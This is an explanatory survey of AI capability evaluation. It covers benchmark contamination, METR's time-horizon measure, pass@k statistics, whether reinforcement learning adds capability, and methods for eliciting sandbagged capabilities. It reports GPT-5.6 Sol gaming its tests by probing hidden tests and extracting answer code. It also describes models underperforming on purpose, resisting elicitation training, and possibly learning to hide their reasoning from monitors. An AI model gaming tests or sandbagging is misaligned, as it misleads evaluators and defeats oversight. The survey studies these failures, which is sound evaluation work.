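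It is sometimes unclear whether a shortcut is a fault. In one of the study's examples, a model had to find six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. It took the sixth root, about 200,162, and tested nearby numbers until six primes gave the right product. Ren and colleagues count this as a shortcut because it replaced the intended number theory. But a whole number has only one factorisation into primes, so a matching product proves the answer. The success is good evidence that the model can solve such problems, though it does little to show that the model knows the intended theory.

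### Test questions in the training data

Whether recalling an answer counts as cheating also depends on the test's purpose. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) points out that many questions in benchmarks such as TriviaQA need only a stored fact. For those questions, recall is the ability being tested. But a remembered answer is contamination if the tester wants to know whether a model can reason.

*Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) reports that models could sometimes answer mathematics questions without writing out any reasoning. The models may have worked out the answers internally or remembered them. The paper describes a check that involves editing the questions, which resembles Harding and Sharadin's test for an attempt. A model relying on memory may repeat its old answer after an edit that changes the meaning, or go wrong when only the wording changes.

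A more drastic check is to delete the sentence that says what to calculate. When *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness* (2025) did this, some models still gave the original answer with the same working. This suggests that they remembered the problem, but not conclusively. The missing question can be easy to guess, as when a problem says that Tom has three apples and buys four more.

These checks can also count in a benchmark's favour. *GeoLaux* (2025), a geometry benchmark, changed the numbers in 159 problems but kept the diagrams' geometry the same. Scores didn't change significantly, and models almost never gave the old answers. It concludes that its dataset is free of leakage, which is slightly too strong. The new numbers rule out memorised answers, but a model that had seen the worked solution could follow the same steps with the new numbers.

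Software repair problems often have no numbers to change. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how the company looked for contamination in this benchmark of 500 coding problems. Each problem comes from a bug that programmers had already fixed in a public project. The model receives a description of the bug and the code from before the fix, and it passes if its own fix satisfies tests that it can't see. The original fixes are online, in the same kind of public code that developers use to train models.

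OpenAI first became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One came from Django, a toolkit for building websites. The hidden tests required a new setting called `edit_only`, which the problem description didn't explicitly ask for. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that this setting was introduced around version 4.1. A pass on a problem like this is evidence of prior exposure rather than skill, because even an excellent programmer would have little chance of guessing the setting's name.

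OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every problem. GPT-5 could see the original repair and had up to 15 turns to draw out information from the other model. A judge model rated how much specific information the other model gave, and for the strongest cases another judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't given the answer away.

All three models had memorized at least some of the benchmark. Given a short piece of one description, GPT-5.2 produced the exact condition that the programmers had added in the repair. Claude Opus 4.5 named the file and function of another repair and quoted a programmer's comment word for word. Given only a problem's identification number, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of the description and the repair, including line numbers.

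Fifteen turns of expert questioning are also atypical conditions. If a model produces the repair under them, its weights contain the repair, but it may not use it in an ordinary test. GPT-5.2's reasoning about `edit_only` is better evidence of such use, because it came while the model was solving the problem. OpenAI also says that models that had seen a problem were more likely to solve it. It doesn't say how many of the 500 problems the models could recall, or how many points this added to their scores, so nobody can correct an old score for the effect.

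### Correct repairs that fail the tests

The same audit found errors in the opposite direction. OpenAI examined 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs, with at least six experienced engineers reviewing each one. It reports that at least 59.4% had flawed tests that reject correct solutions. Its detailed breakdown is slightly broader and includes faults in the problem descriptions:

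- In 35.5% of the problems, the tests insisted on details that a correct repair didn't need. One imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appeared nowhere in the description, so a working repair with any other name failed.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for extra features. One description covered a single fault in a mathematical function, while the tests covered three.
- The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

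The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose problems that a strong model had trouble with. But it amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of the full 500. A model that failed all of these could score at most about 84%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, so a model had little room left to improve without passing some of them.

Contamination distorts scores more when the tests are flawed. If a test requires a function name that the task doesn't give, a capable model that has never seen the repair fails because it picks a different name, while a model that remembers the repair passes. The scores then understate the first model's ability and overstate the second's, and the difference between them may reflect the models' training data more than their programming ability.

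OpenAI has stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommends SWE-bench Pro instead. Its questioning method also found some contamination in SWE-bench Pro, but less often, and no model could reproduce a complete fix word for word.

### GPT-5.6 Sol and the 50% time horizon

A model can also pass a test it has never seen by attacking the test itself. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did this so often that it disrupted a pre-release evaluation by METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what the most advanced models can do.

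METR's main measure is the 50% time horizon, introduced in METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). Skilled people do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and METR records how long they take. A model then attempts the same tasks. Models nearly always succeed at tasks that take people a few minutes and succeed less often as the tasks get longer. METR fits a curve to the results, which has the form

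P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*b*),

where *t* is the time a person needs, *b* controls how steeply success falls with length, and *h* is the time horizon. When *t* equals *h*, the probability is one half. A horizon of ten hours therefore means that the model completes about half of the tasks that take a person ten hours. It doesn't mean that the model works for ten hours, as eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains.

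The longest tasks greatly affect the estimate for a strong model. If the model passes most of them, the curve stays above 50% over the whole range of tasks, so *h* must be extrapolated.

METR counts a run as cheating if the model improves its result by exploiting a bug in the test environment or by using a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with its ReAct harness. Sol's time horizon depends on how METR treats those runs.

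| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | more than 270 hours | none given |

METR's standard method counts cheating as failure. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* reports that this method puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. If cheating runs are discarded instead, the upper end of the interval is more than five years of full-time work.

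### Which reading matches "can"

Suppose Sol makes ten attempts at a long programming task. It succeeds honestly twice, fails honestly twice and cheats six times. Its success rate is 20% if the cheating attempts count as failures, 50% if METR discards them and 80% if they count as successes. The right figure depends on how many of those six attempts would have succeeded without cheating, which can't be determined from the attempts themselves.

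METR wants to know whether Sol can do the work, and a model that copies the expected answer from hidden source code hasn't shown that it could have written the program. Counting the six as successes would be right if the claim were that Sol can get a task marked as passed.

Discarding the cheating runs best fits the meaning of "can" in principle. Harding and Sharadin would drop any run in which the model wasn't attempting the task, and a run spent extracting the answer is arguably one of those. But the remaining runs may not be representative. In the example, discarding the six cheating runs amounts to assuming that Sol would have solved three of them, the same proportion as in its honest runs. If it cheats mainly when it is stuck, it would have solved fewer. In the real evaluation, discarding runs also left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate.

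Counting the six as failures treats Sol as unable to do something it may not have tried to do. This is too harsh as a measure of ability, but it gives a cautious minimum. If METR caught every case of cheating, Sol's honest success rate should be at least this high, apart from sampling error. A company deciding whether to rely on Sol for long projects could reasonably use the 11.3 hours, but a safety evaluator needs to know how capable the model might be, which a minimum doesn't show.

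METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. The estimate depends too heavily on which runs METR identifies as cheating and how it treats them. The highest figure is well beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks, and discarding the cheating runs leaves too little data. METR also believes that the harness's prompts and the wording of the instructions affect how often a model cheats, so even the lowest figure could change without any change to the model.

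METR may also have missed some cheating, and any cheating it missed counts as success under all three treatments. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says that an AI review of GPT-5's reasoning uncovered many cases of cheating. Such a review depends on the model reasoning candidly. METR praises OpenAI for not training Sol against its written reasoning, because such training could have taught the model to hide its intentions. METR also warns that a future model may show fewer faults only because it has learned to avoid detection.

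METR therefore judged the risk from Sol using benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities instead. This evidence led it to believe that Sol wasn't far ahead of other leading models in software and research, and it concluded that Sol wouldn't make fully automated AI research possible. OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication, though METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

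Repairing the tests would be better than choosing among the three treatments. If METR closed the loopholes and reran the affected tasks, it could see how many Sol solved without exploiting them. Longer tasks would also help, because the data would then cover more of the curve. METR has since added some in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update also includes more open-ended work that people grade. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Human graders can make mistakes, but a model can't pass such a task by reading a hidden test file.

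### What a cheating run does show

Finding and exploiting a flaw in a test is itself a capability. To learn about a hidden test suite through its submissions, Sol had to work out how the grader handled them and write code that exploited this. The run is direct evidence of some skill at probing software, though it is only weak evidence about whether Sol could have completed the assigned task. It is also evidence of propensity, since Sol chose this route when it could have attempted the task honestly.

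Using a loophole is also limited evidence that a model is skilled at finding and using flaws in tests, because the loophole may be so obvious that any competent programmer would notice it. METR's task suite wasn't designed to measure how hard its own flaws are to find. A tester could measure this skill by planting flaws of varying difficulty in new test environments, instructing the model to look for them, and counting how many it found and used.

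## Repeated attempts, rare successes and reliability

Language models usually sample their answers, so a model can fail a task on its first attempt and solve it on its fortieth. Whether a tester sees a success then depends partly on how many attempts the budget allows. If the model has probability *p* of succeeding on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, all *k* of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. The chance of at least one success is therefore

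pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

A model with a 2% chance per attempt has an 18% chance of succeeding at least once in 10 attempts and an 87% chance in 100.

Testers don't know *p*, and putting the observed success rate into this formula gives an answer that is too low on average. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), the paper on OpenAI's early coding model Codex, introduced the estimator that most researchers now use. The tester collects *n* attempts, counts the *c* that succeed, and works out what share of all possible groups of *k* attempts contain at least one success:

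1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. Suppose one attempt in ten succeeds and the tester wants pass@5. Ten attempts form 252 groups of five, and 126 of those leave out the success, so the estimate is 50%. The simpler method, with *p* = 0.1, would give 41%.

*Beyond Pass@k* (2026) points out that the estimator needs independent attempts and an *n* that is reasonably large relative to *k*. It also describes a misuse in which *n* is the number of checks run on a single program. A broken program that passes eight of its ten checks would then have a pass@3 of 100%, because any three checks include at least one that it passes.

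The formula also applies to only one task at a time. Suppose a model's average success rate over 100 tasks is 2%. If it has a 2% chance on every task, its pass@100 is 87%. If it always solves two of the tasks and never solves the others, its pass@100 is still 2%. So the average for single attempts doesn't determine the success rate for repeated attempts, and the ranking of two models can reverse when they get more attempts. *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (2024) illustrates this with two invented sets of success rates on three problems. The table applies the formula to them.

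| Attempts per problem | Rates of 0.1%, 70% and 90% | Rates of 5%, 10% and 25% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53% | 13% |
| 10 | 67% | 67% |
| 100 | 70% | 99.8% |

The set with the lower average overtakes the other at the eleventh attempt, somewhat earlier than the paper's estimate of about 20. This happens because none of its problems is nearly impossible.

### Who can use a rare success

Pass@*k* is the right measure for an attacker who can check the results and try again. Someone using a model to break into a computer knows when an attempt has worked, and 99 failures may waste only computing time. Pass@*k* overstates the attacker's chances if a failure can end the attack. Suppose each attempt has a 2% chance of success, and each failure has a 5% chance of alerting a defender who ends the attack. Each attempt then has a 0.02 probability of succeeding and a 0.98 × 0.05, or 0.049, probability of alerting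 the defender. The attacker gets in before the defender is alerted at most about 29% of the time (0.02 / 0.069), however many attempts the budget allows.

Pass@*k* is misleading for a user who can't tell which answer is right. A patient who collects 100 diagnoses, two of them correct, and picks one at random has a 2% chance of being right, the same as if they had asked only once. Choosing the most common diagnosis may do even worse if the model tends to repeat the same mistake.

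Pass@k also rewards guessing. A model that picks at random among four options has a pass@10 of 94%, so the measure is nearly useless for multiple-choice questions. It works much better for programs that have to pass a long list of tests, because a random guess almost never passes them all.

### What a few attempts can establish

Ten failures in a row are weak evidence of inability, because a model with a 2% success rate would produce them 82% of the time. Even a model with a 26% success rate would fail ten times in a row about 5% of the time, so zero successes in ten attempts gives an upper bound of 26% at 95% confidence. For larger samples, the upper bound after *n* attempts without a success is roughly 3/*n*. A tester who wants to show that the rate is below 1% therefore needs about 300 attempts without a success.

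A few successes in a small number of attempts give only a rough estimate of a model's success rate. If a model completes a simulated attack on a computer network in three attempts out of ten, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate runs from about 7% to 65%. Three or more successes would be very unlikely at a true rate of 7%, and three or fewer would be just as unlikely at 65%. The result shows that the model can succeed under those conditions, but not whether an attacker should expect to need two attempts or fifteen.

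These bounds describe one task under one set of conditions. Ten attempts at the same exercise don't show how the model would do on a different exercise, and 10 attempts at each of 20 exercises provide much less information than one attempt at each of 200. More attempts also can't correct for a broken tool that makes every attempt fail.

### The best of fifty prompts

Chance can also mislead a tester who runs each set-up once and reports the best result. Suppose 50 prompts all have a true accuracy of 50%, and the tester tries each on 100 items with independent errors. The scores will have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The highest of 50 such scores is, on average, about 2.25 standard deviations above the mean, so the top-scoring prompt will score around 61%, though its expected score on new items is still 50%.

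The independence assumption makes this example somewhat extreme. Testers usually try every prompt on the same items, and a hard item tends to be hard whatever the prompt. This shared variation moves all the scores up or down together without widening the gaps between them. If it made up three quarters of the variance, the top score would average about 56%. With independent errors but 1,000 items per prompt, the top score would average about 54%.

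When prompts differ in quality, part of the winner's lead is real, and testing on fresh items measures how much. The International Network advises holding back 20–30% of the items, which serves this purpose if the held-back set is large enough. Testing on 25 fresh items removes the bias but leaves a standard error of 10 points, about as large as the illusion in the example.

### Does reinforcement learning add capability?

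A dispute about training centers on how to interpret rare successes. Developers often use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the model's answers. This training raises the success rate on a single attempt. It may teach the model to solve new problems, or it may only make the model more likely to produce solutions it already produced occasionally.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argued for the second explanation. They compared base models, which have not had this training, with their trained versions on mathematics, coding and visual problems. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but as the number of attempts grew into the tens or hundreds, the base models caught up and then overtook them. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems,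 the base version of a 32-billion-parameter model was about 9% ahead at 128 attempts.

On AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics competition, the base model could also solve nearly every problem that the trained model solved. The base model also assigned high probability to the trained model's solutions, though Yue and colleagues checked this on only two problems. They concluded that current training of this kind makes models more efficient at finding solutions but does not extend them beyond the base model's limits. Training a model on a stronger model's written solutions did extend those limits.

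*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found the same crossing with another model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The table gives pass@*k* before and after training with GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm.

| Test | Version | 1 attempt | 4 | 8 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | Base | 64.5% | 83.8% | 88.2% | 96.2% |
| MATH-500 | Trained | 77.5% | 84.6% | 86.6% | 93.0% |
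| AIME 2025 | Base | 7.4% | 16.0% | 20.9% | 53.3% |
| AIME 2025 | Trained | 10.8% | 19.1% | 22.6% | 46.7% |

AIME has only 30 problems a year, so the base model's lead there at 256 attempts comes down to two problems.

### Lucky guesses and sound reasoning

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, replied that base models use bad reasoning to reach many of the right answers they find only after repeated attempts. The worry is reasonable because every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would get about 64% of the problems right within 1,024 attempts.

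A stricter measure counts an attempt only if both the answer and the written reasoning are correct. An 8-billion-parameter model judged the reasoning in each solution several times. On AIME 2024 and 2025, the trained version of Qwen2.5-32B stayed ahead of its base model up to 1,024 attempts. The 2025 problems are especially useful because they were released after the base model's training data ended. The advantage was less apparent on two easier benchmarks and absent on Minerva.

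Yue and colleagues had anticipated the objection and read some of the solutions to problems that a model solved in fewer than 5% of its attempts, where luck was most likely. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and for five of six on AIME 2024, leaving out an ambiguous case. Their coding results also show base models catching up, and lucky guesses can explain very little of that.

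The two groups' evidence on AIME is hard to compare because Yue and colleagues used human readers on very few problems, while Wen and colleagues used an AI judge on many more solutions. If the judge wrongly approved flawed reasoning, that would tend to help the base model at large *k* and narrow the gap, so such errors can't easily explain the result. But the judge could have widened the gap if it rejected sound reasoning that skipped steps. This is a real possibility because Wen and colleagues required reasoning to be complete as well as accurate, and base models haven't been trained to set out their work.

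Wen and colleagues also offer a proof that rewarding correct answers encourages sound reasoning. Suppose 20% of a model's attempts use sound reasoning and the rest use flawed reasoning. Sound attempts reach the right answer 90% of the time and flawed ones 10% of the time. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the average reward is 0.26. Sound attempts earn 0.64 more than this on average and flawed ones 0.16 less, so training makes sound reasoning more common. But the proof starts from sound attempts the model already makes, so it doesn't establish that training adds sound reasoning the model could never have produced before.

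### Gains that the total hides

A model can learn to solve new problems even as its pass@256 falls, because the total combines gains and losses. Chen and colleagues found that some problems the base model had failed in all 256 attempts were solved during training, while a larger number of previously solvable problems were no longer solved. A few of the apparent gains may be noise, which they analyse in an appendix. A problem with a 0.5% success rate has a 28% chance of 256 straight failures.

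Chen and colleagues attribute the losses to the fact that most of the training goes to problems the model can already solve. In each round, the model makes eight attempts at a problem. One success in eight suggests a success rate of about 12.5%, at which pass@256 is practically 100%. Further training on that problem can't raise pass@256, but it can make the model's solutions less varied. When they trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on the harder benchmarks. This result is better evidence of new solutions than the tracking, because the experiment changed the suspected cause of the losses.

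Two other papers reach similar conclusions. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) finds that the losses occur on problems the base model solved only rarely, where the model can settle on a common wrong approach during training before it has produced a right one. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) finds that learning hard problems can extend what a model solves, but the model forgets easier ones in the process. Pass@*k* can rise on unfamiliar kinds of task, where there is less forgetting.

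In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) tested a model with only a billion parameters on GSM8K. Between the earliest and latest stages of training they examined, its success rate rose from 58.0% to 61.3% with one attempt per problem and from 94.5% to 96.9% with 256. They still think that training only made existing solutions more frequent, partly because the model's internal signals of a reasoning mistake hardly changed. The result can't be used to settle whether they are right, because the rise at 256 attempts amounts to three problems out of 128 and the earliest stage was already 200 steps into training.

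### Capability as a threshold

The two sides also use different standards for saying that a model can do something. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) set explicit thresholds in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives*. A model lacks the capability for a problem if its success rate is below 2.3%, the upper bound on the rate after 128 attempts without a success. It has the capability if the rate is at least 12.5%, or one expected success in eight attempts. Rates in between are transitional.

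On this definition, training can create a capability just by making each step more reliable. Suppose a problem has five steps and the model gets each one right 30% of the time, independently. Its chance of solving the whole problem is 0.3^5, or 0.24%. If training raises the success rate on each step to 70%, that chance rises to 0.7^5, or 17%, and the problem goes from impossible to feasible without the model learning any new kind of step.

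Wang and colleagues tested this with four invented systems of symbols. In one, the model combines groups of letters by adding their positions in the alphabet, so that A, C, Z and B, B, C give B, D, B. They trained models only on single operations and then tested them on chains of two to five. After training, the models could solve 22.6% of the problems that the base models had failed in all 128 attempts, with an average success rate of about 60%. The models also got worse at some skills they had already mastered.

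The experiment is good evidence that practice on single steps can make longer problems solvable, but the claim that the base models were "fundamentally devoid" of the capability is too strong. A model with a 0.24% success rate has about a 73% chance of failing 128 times in a row, but a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,024 attempts. Even if they agreed on these numbers, Wang and colleagues would say that the model lacks the capability, while Yue and colleagues, given enough attempts, would say that the problem is within its reach.

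Harding and Sharadin's reliability requirement supports the stricter standard for judging the model by itself, since one success in 400 attempts is not reliable. But a system that runs the same model a thousand times and checks each answer automatically can solve the problem. The base model's rare successes therefore matter to a safety evaluator wherever answers are easy to check automatically.

Reinforcement learning clearly makes models produce solutions they could already find more often, and in some experiments it also lets them solve problems they had previously failed to solve in hundreds of attempts. The models studied by Yue, Wen, Chen, Wang and their colleagues had at most 32 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence about the largest commercial models, whose developers may use far more reinforcement learning.

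### Half the time or four times in five

People who delegate work to a model usually care more about how often it fails than about its rare successes. A model that succeeds on 90% of attempts at a routine job will succeed eight times in a row only 43% of the time (0.9^8).

METR's results show that a model's time horizon, and its rank among other models, can depend heavily on the required success rate. On METR's original set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, had a 50% time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, the highest METR had published at the time. Its 80% horizon was only 27 minutes, which The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* describes as about the same as older models. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a slightly longer 80% horizon of 32 minutes, according to METR's *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50%-time horizon of around 4 hrs 49*.

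The gap between Opus 4.5's 50% and 80% horizons comes from the shallow slope of the curve that METR fits to the results. The model's success rate falls slowly as tasks get longer, so it sometimes completes very long tasks and sometimes fails short ones. The two horizons imply a steepness, *b* in METR's formula, of about 0.58. A model with the same 50% horizon and a *b* of 2 would have an 80% horizon of nearly two and a half hours. Extending Opus 4.5's curve to a 95% success rate gives a horizon of about two minutes, though the curve's shape is less certain that far from the middle.

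Saying that Opus 4.5 "can do" five-hour tasks leaves all this out. The description would be reasonable for a programmer who reviews every result and can discard half of them, but badly misleading for a company that wants to leave the model unsupervised. The 50% rate is also an average over different tasks. The model may solve half of them every time and the rest never, so a second attempt won't necessarily succeed on half of the failures.

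The 50% figure is uncertain. METR said that it had too few long tasks to set a trustworthy upper limit, but that it would be surprised by a true horizon above 20 hours. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) expanded the task set from 170 to 228 tasks, and the number that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. The added tasks narrowed the confidence intervals for strong models. The estimates also shifted, mostly because of the new mix of tasks and random variation between runs.

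### Estimating a level of ability

Instead of asking whether a model can do one task, a tester can estimate its ability from many tasks of known difficulty. Item response models, which come from the design of exams, put ability and difficulty on the same scale. In the simplest version, a model with ability *a* solves a task of difficulty *d* with probability

1 / (1 + e^(*d* − *a*)).

When a model's ability equals a task's difficulty, its chance of success is one half. METR's curve has nearly the same form, with difficulty measured as the logarithm of the time a person needs for the task.

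Suppose a model attempts five tasks, with difficulties from −2 to 2, and solves the three easiest. The best estimate of its ability is about 0.6, the value at which its predicted chances of success on the five tasks add up to three.

| Difficulty | Result | Predicted chance at ability 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | Solved | 93% |
| −1 | Solved | 83% |
| 0 | Solved | 64% |
| 1 | Failed | 40% |
| 2 | Failed | 20% |

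The estimate also predicts results on new tasks, such as a 29% chance of success at difficulty 1.5. But with only five tasks, the 95% interval runs from roughly −1.6 to 2.7, which includes both weak and very strong models. This version of the method uses only the number of successes, so a model that solved the three hardest tasks and failed the two easiest would get the same estimate of 0.6. That pattern should make a tester suspect that answers to the hard tasks leaked or that the easy tasks are faulty.

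A single scale is too simple when a task needs several abilities. *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (Burden, Voudouris and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an agent in a simulated world that has to fetch a reward hidden behind a wall. The agent must understand that the hidden reward still exists, remember where it is, and find a way there, so a failure could come from lacking any of these abilities.

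Results on other tasks can make a failure more informative. Suppose an agent has each ability independently with probability 0.5, and passes a task 90% of the time if it has every ability the task needs and 5% of the time otherwise. Failing the hidden-reward task then lowers the probability that the agent understands hidden objects only from 50% to 44%. If the agent has also passed a task that needs only memory and a task that needs only navigation, the same failure lowers that probability from 50% to 16%.

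Burden and colleagues do this with graded abilities and detailed descriptions of what each task demands, such as how long the reward stays hidden. They need results from only one agent, whereas item response models usually estimate difficulties from a population of test-takers. Each new AI release changes that population, which can change the estimates for older systems.

To test the method, one team of researchers invented 30 agents with known abilities, and another team tried to infer those abilities from the agents' results. The second team described about 75% of the agents correctly. It did well with agents that had one specific weakness, but it couldn't detect those that imitated an understanding of hidden objects by going to the place where the reward was last visible. It also misjudged an agent that understood hidden objects only in tasks with cups. The statistical model had no variable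 for the type of task, so the agent's failures in other tasks looked like a general lack of understanding.

Test conditions cause the same problem when a statistical model omits them. Suppose a poor harness lowers an AI model's chance of success on every task, as if each were one unit harder. The results will fit the curve perfectly, but the estimated ability will be one unit too low. Data from a single harness show only the combined effect of the AI model and the harness. Running the same tasks in a second harness shows the difference between the two harnesses, but not the effect of either one alone. If the conditions hurt only some tasks, for instance because long ones run out of tokens, the lower success rate on those tasks looks like extra difficulty or a missing skill. A tester can avoid this confusion by recording each task's token limit and varying it independently of the task's length.

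## Fine-tuning as a test for hidden capability

Giving a model more attempts won't reveal a capability if the model has learned to answer badly on the test, because its later answers will be as bad as its first. Researchers call it sandbagging when a model performs below its capability on a test, either as a strategy or because it was trained to. A capability can also stay hidden without such training. Greenblatt and colleagues cite research in which some language models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated.

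A tester who suspects a hidden capability can fine-tune the model on a few correct answers and test it again. One solved problem is too little to teach organic chemistry, so if a model's chemistry score jumps after training on one, the model probably had the capability already and the training only got the model to use it. If long training on good examples doesn't raise the score, the model may lack the capability. Both conclusions can be wrong, since some skills are simple enough to learn from one example, and some training fails to bring out a skill that is present. To measure how well the method works, researchers need models whose hidden capabilities they already know.

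### Models with a known hidden capability

Greenblatt and colleagues make such models by training a strong model to imitate a much weaker one unless the prompt contains a password. They collect answers to the same kind of problem from both models, then fine-tune the strong model on its own answers for prompts with the password and on the weak model's answers for prompts without it. Without the password, the resulting password-locked model performs about as badly as the weak model.

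The usual password was "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!", placed before and after the problem. Most of the training prompts with weak answers contained a wrong password, such as a remark about swordfish or the opening moves of a chess game. The model therefore had to recognise one particular sentence rather than react to any unexpected text.

The password doesn't help solve the problem, so a high score with it shows that the capability is in the weights. The researchers also use that score as the ceiling when they judge each attempt to restore performance without the password. The table shows what happened when Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned locked models on good demonstrations of four tasks.

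| Task | Locked model | Weak model it imitated | Effect of good demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing programs | Deepseek-7B-Coder | Pythia-1B | Close to the ceiling, with one demonstration often doing most of the work |
| Competition mathematics | Deepseek-7B-Math | Pythia-1B | The same |
| Explaining faults in programs | Deepseek-7B-Coder | Pythia-1B | Fast improvement that stopped well below the ceiling |
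| Multiple-choice exam questions (MMLU) | Mistral-7B | Pythia-7B | Close to the ceiling after a few hundred demonstrations |

On the three tasks with long answers, 512 demonstrations were not much better than four. MMLU probably needed more because each of its demonstrations is a single letter. A choice among four options carries at most two bits, so 300 answers carry at most 600 bits, which a single page of code could match.

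The shortfall on explaining faults came from the demonstrations. The locked model had learned this task through reinforcement learning, which had made it better than training on the reference explanations could. When the researchers used the strong model's explanations as demonstrations, performance nearly reached the ceiling. A tester without those explanations would have underestimated the model, however many reference explanations they used.

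Poor demonstrations caused a similar problem. After training on answers from Llama 7B, an older and weaker model, the locked models did better than Llama 7B but often far worse than they did with the password. Greenblatt and colleagues think this weakens the conclusions of Anthropic's evaluation of Claude 3, which used demonstrations from an earlier Claude. If a model's hidden capability exceeds that of any person or earlier model, nobody can write demonstrations good enough to reveal all of it.

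### Rewards instead of demonstrations

Testers can use reinforcement learning when nobody can write a good answer but someone can recognise one. In one of the methods that Greenblatt and colleagues tried, the model attempts 640 problems, a grader picks the best 64 attempts, and the model trains on those. This cycle runs 50 times. If the model solves 2% of the problems at first, about 13 of its 640 attempts succeed, and they make up 20% of the next training set. The model therefore trains on a much higher share of correct answers than it produces by itself.

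Reinforcement learning only works here if some attempts succeed. When all 640 fail, the 64 "best" are a random selection and the training reinforces nothing useful. A model that succeeds once in 100,000 attempts has a 73% chance of never succeeding in a run of 32,000. Consistent with this, reinforcement learning restored most of the locked models' performance at writing programs and explaining faults, but did much worse on mathematics when the weak model was Pythia-1B, which hardly ever solves such problems. Training a little on mediocre demonstrations first often helped, presumably because it produced the first few successes.

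A model might also avoid the behaviour that reinforcement learning would reward. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) trained models to underperform selectively, and these models resisted reinforcement learning meant to bring out their skills in biosecurity and AI research. So when reinforcement learning fails to raise a score, the tester should check whether the model ever succeeded during training. If it never did, the training hardly tested whether the model had the capability.

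### Methods that leave the weights alone

Fine-tuning needs access to the weights, and it changes the model the tester wanted to measure. Activation steering avoids the second problem. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. Steering alters these numbers while the model runs, usually by adding a fixed amount in a chosen direction.

*The Elicitation Game* (2025), by Hofstätter and colleagues, compared steering with prompting and fine-tuning on models with hidden capabilities. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026) report in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* that prompting and fine-tuning could bring out the capabilities in that study, but steering failed. Only fine-tuning worked when the task was writing programs, and Hofstätter and colleagues recommended it as the method to use.

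Le and colleagues dispute the finding about steering, arguing that the usual method moves the activations in the right direction but not to the right position. In one locked model, they measured a quantity that was about −28 without the password and +68 with it. When they set it to values in between, accuracy stayed low until the quantity approached roughly +31, then rose steeply. Setting it to zero, a common form of steering, recovered only 26% of the missing performance because zero is below that threshold. Setting it to its value with the password recovered nearly all of the missing performance.

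On multiple-choice questions, this method recovered 94–101% of the missing performance in eleven locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, about as much as fine-tuning did. Le and colleagues also tried it on three models that Hofstätter and colleagues had released. It recovered 99% and 94% in two versions of Mistral 7B, but only 44% in Gemma 2 9B.

These results are good evidence that the capability was intact behind a simple switch. They are weaker evidence that steering can replace fine-tuning in an audit, because Le and colleagues found the right values by running the locked models with the password. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) points out that an evaluator who knows the password has no need for elicitation. That paper instead uses the model's activations after the tester has written the beginning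 of the model's answer, a technique called prefilling. Prefilling brings back part of the hidden performance without training or demonstrations. Le and colleagues suggest that a few honest examples could also supply the right values.

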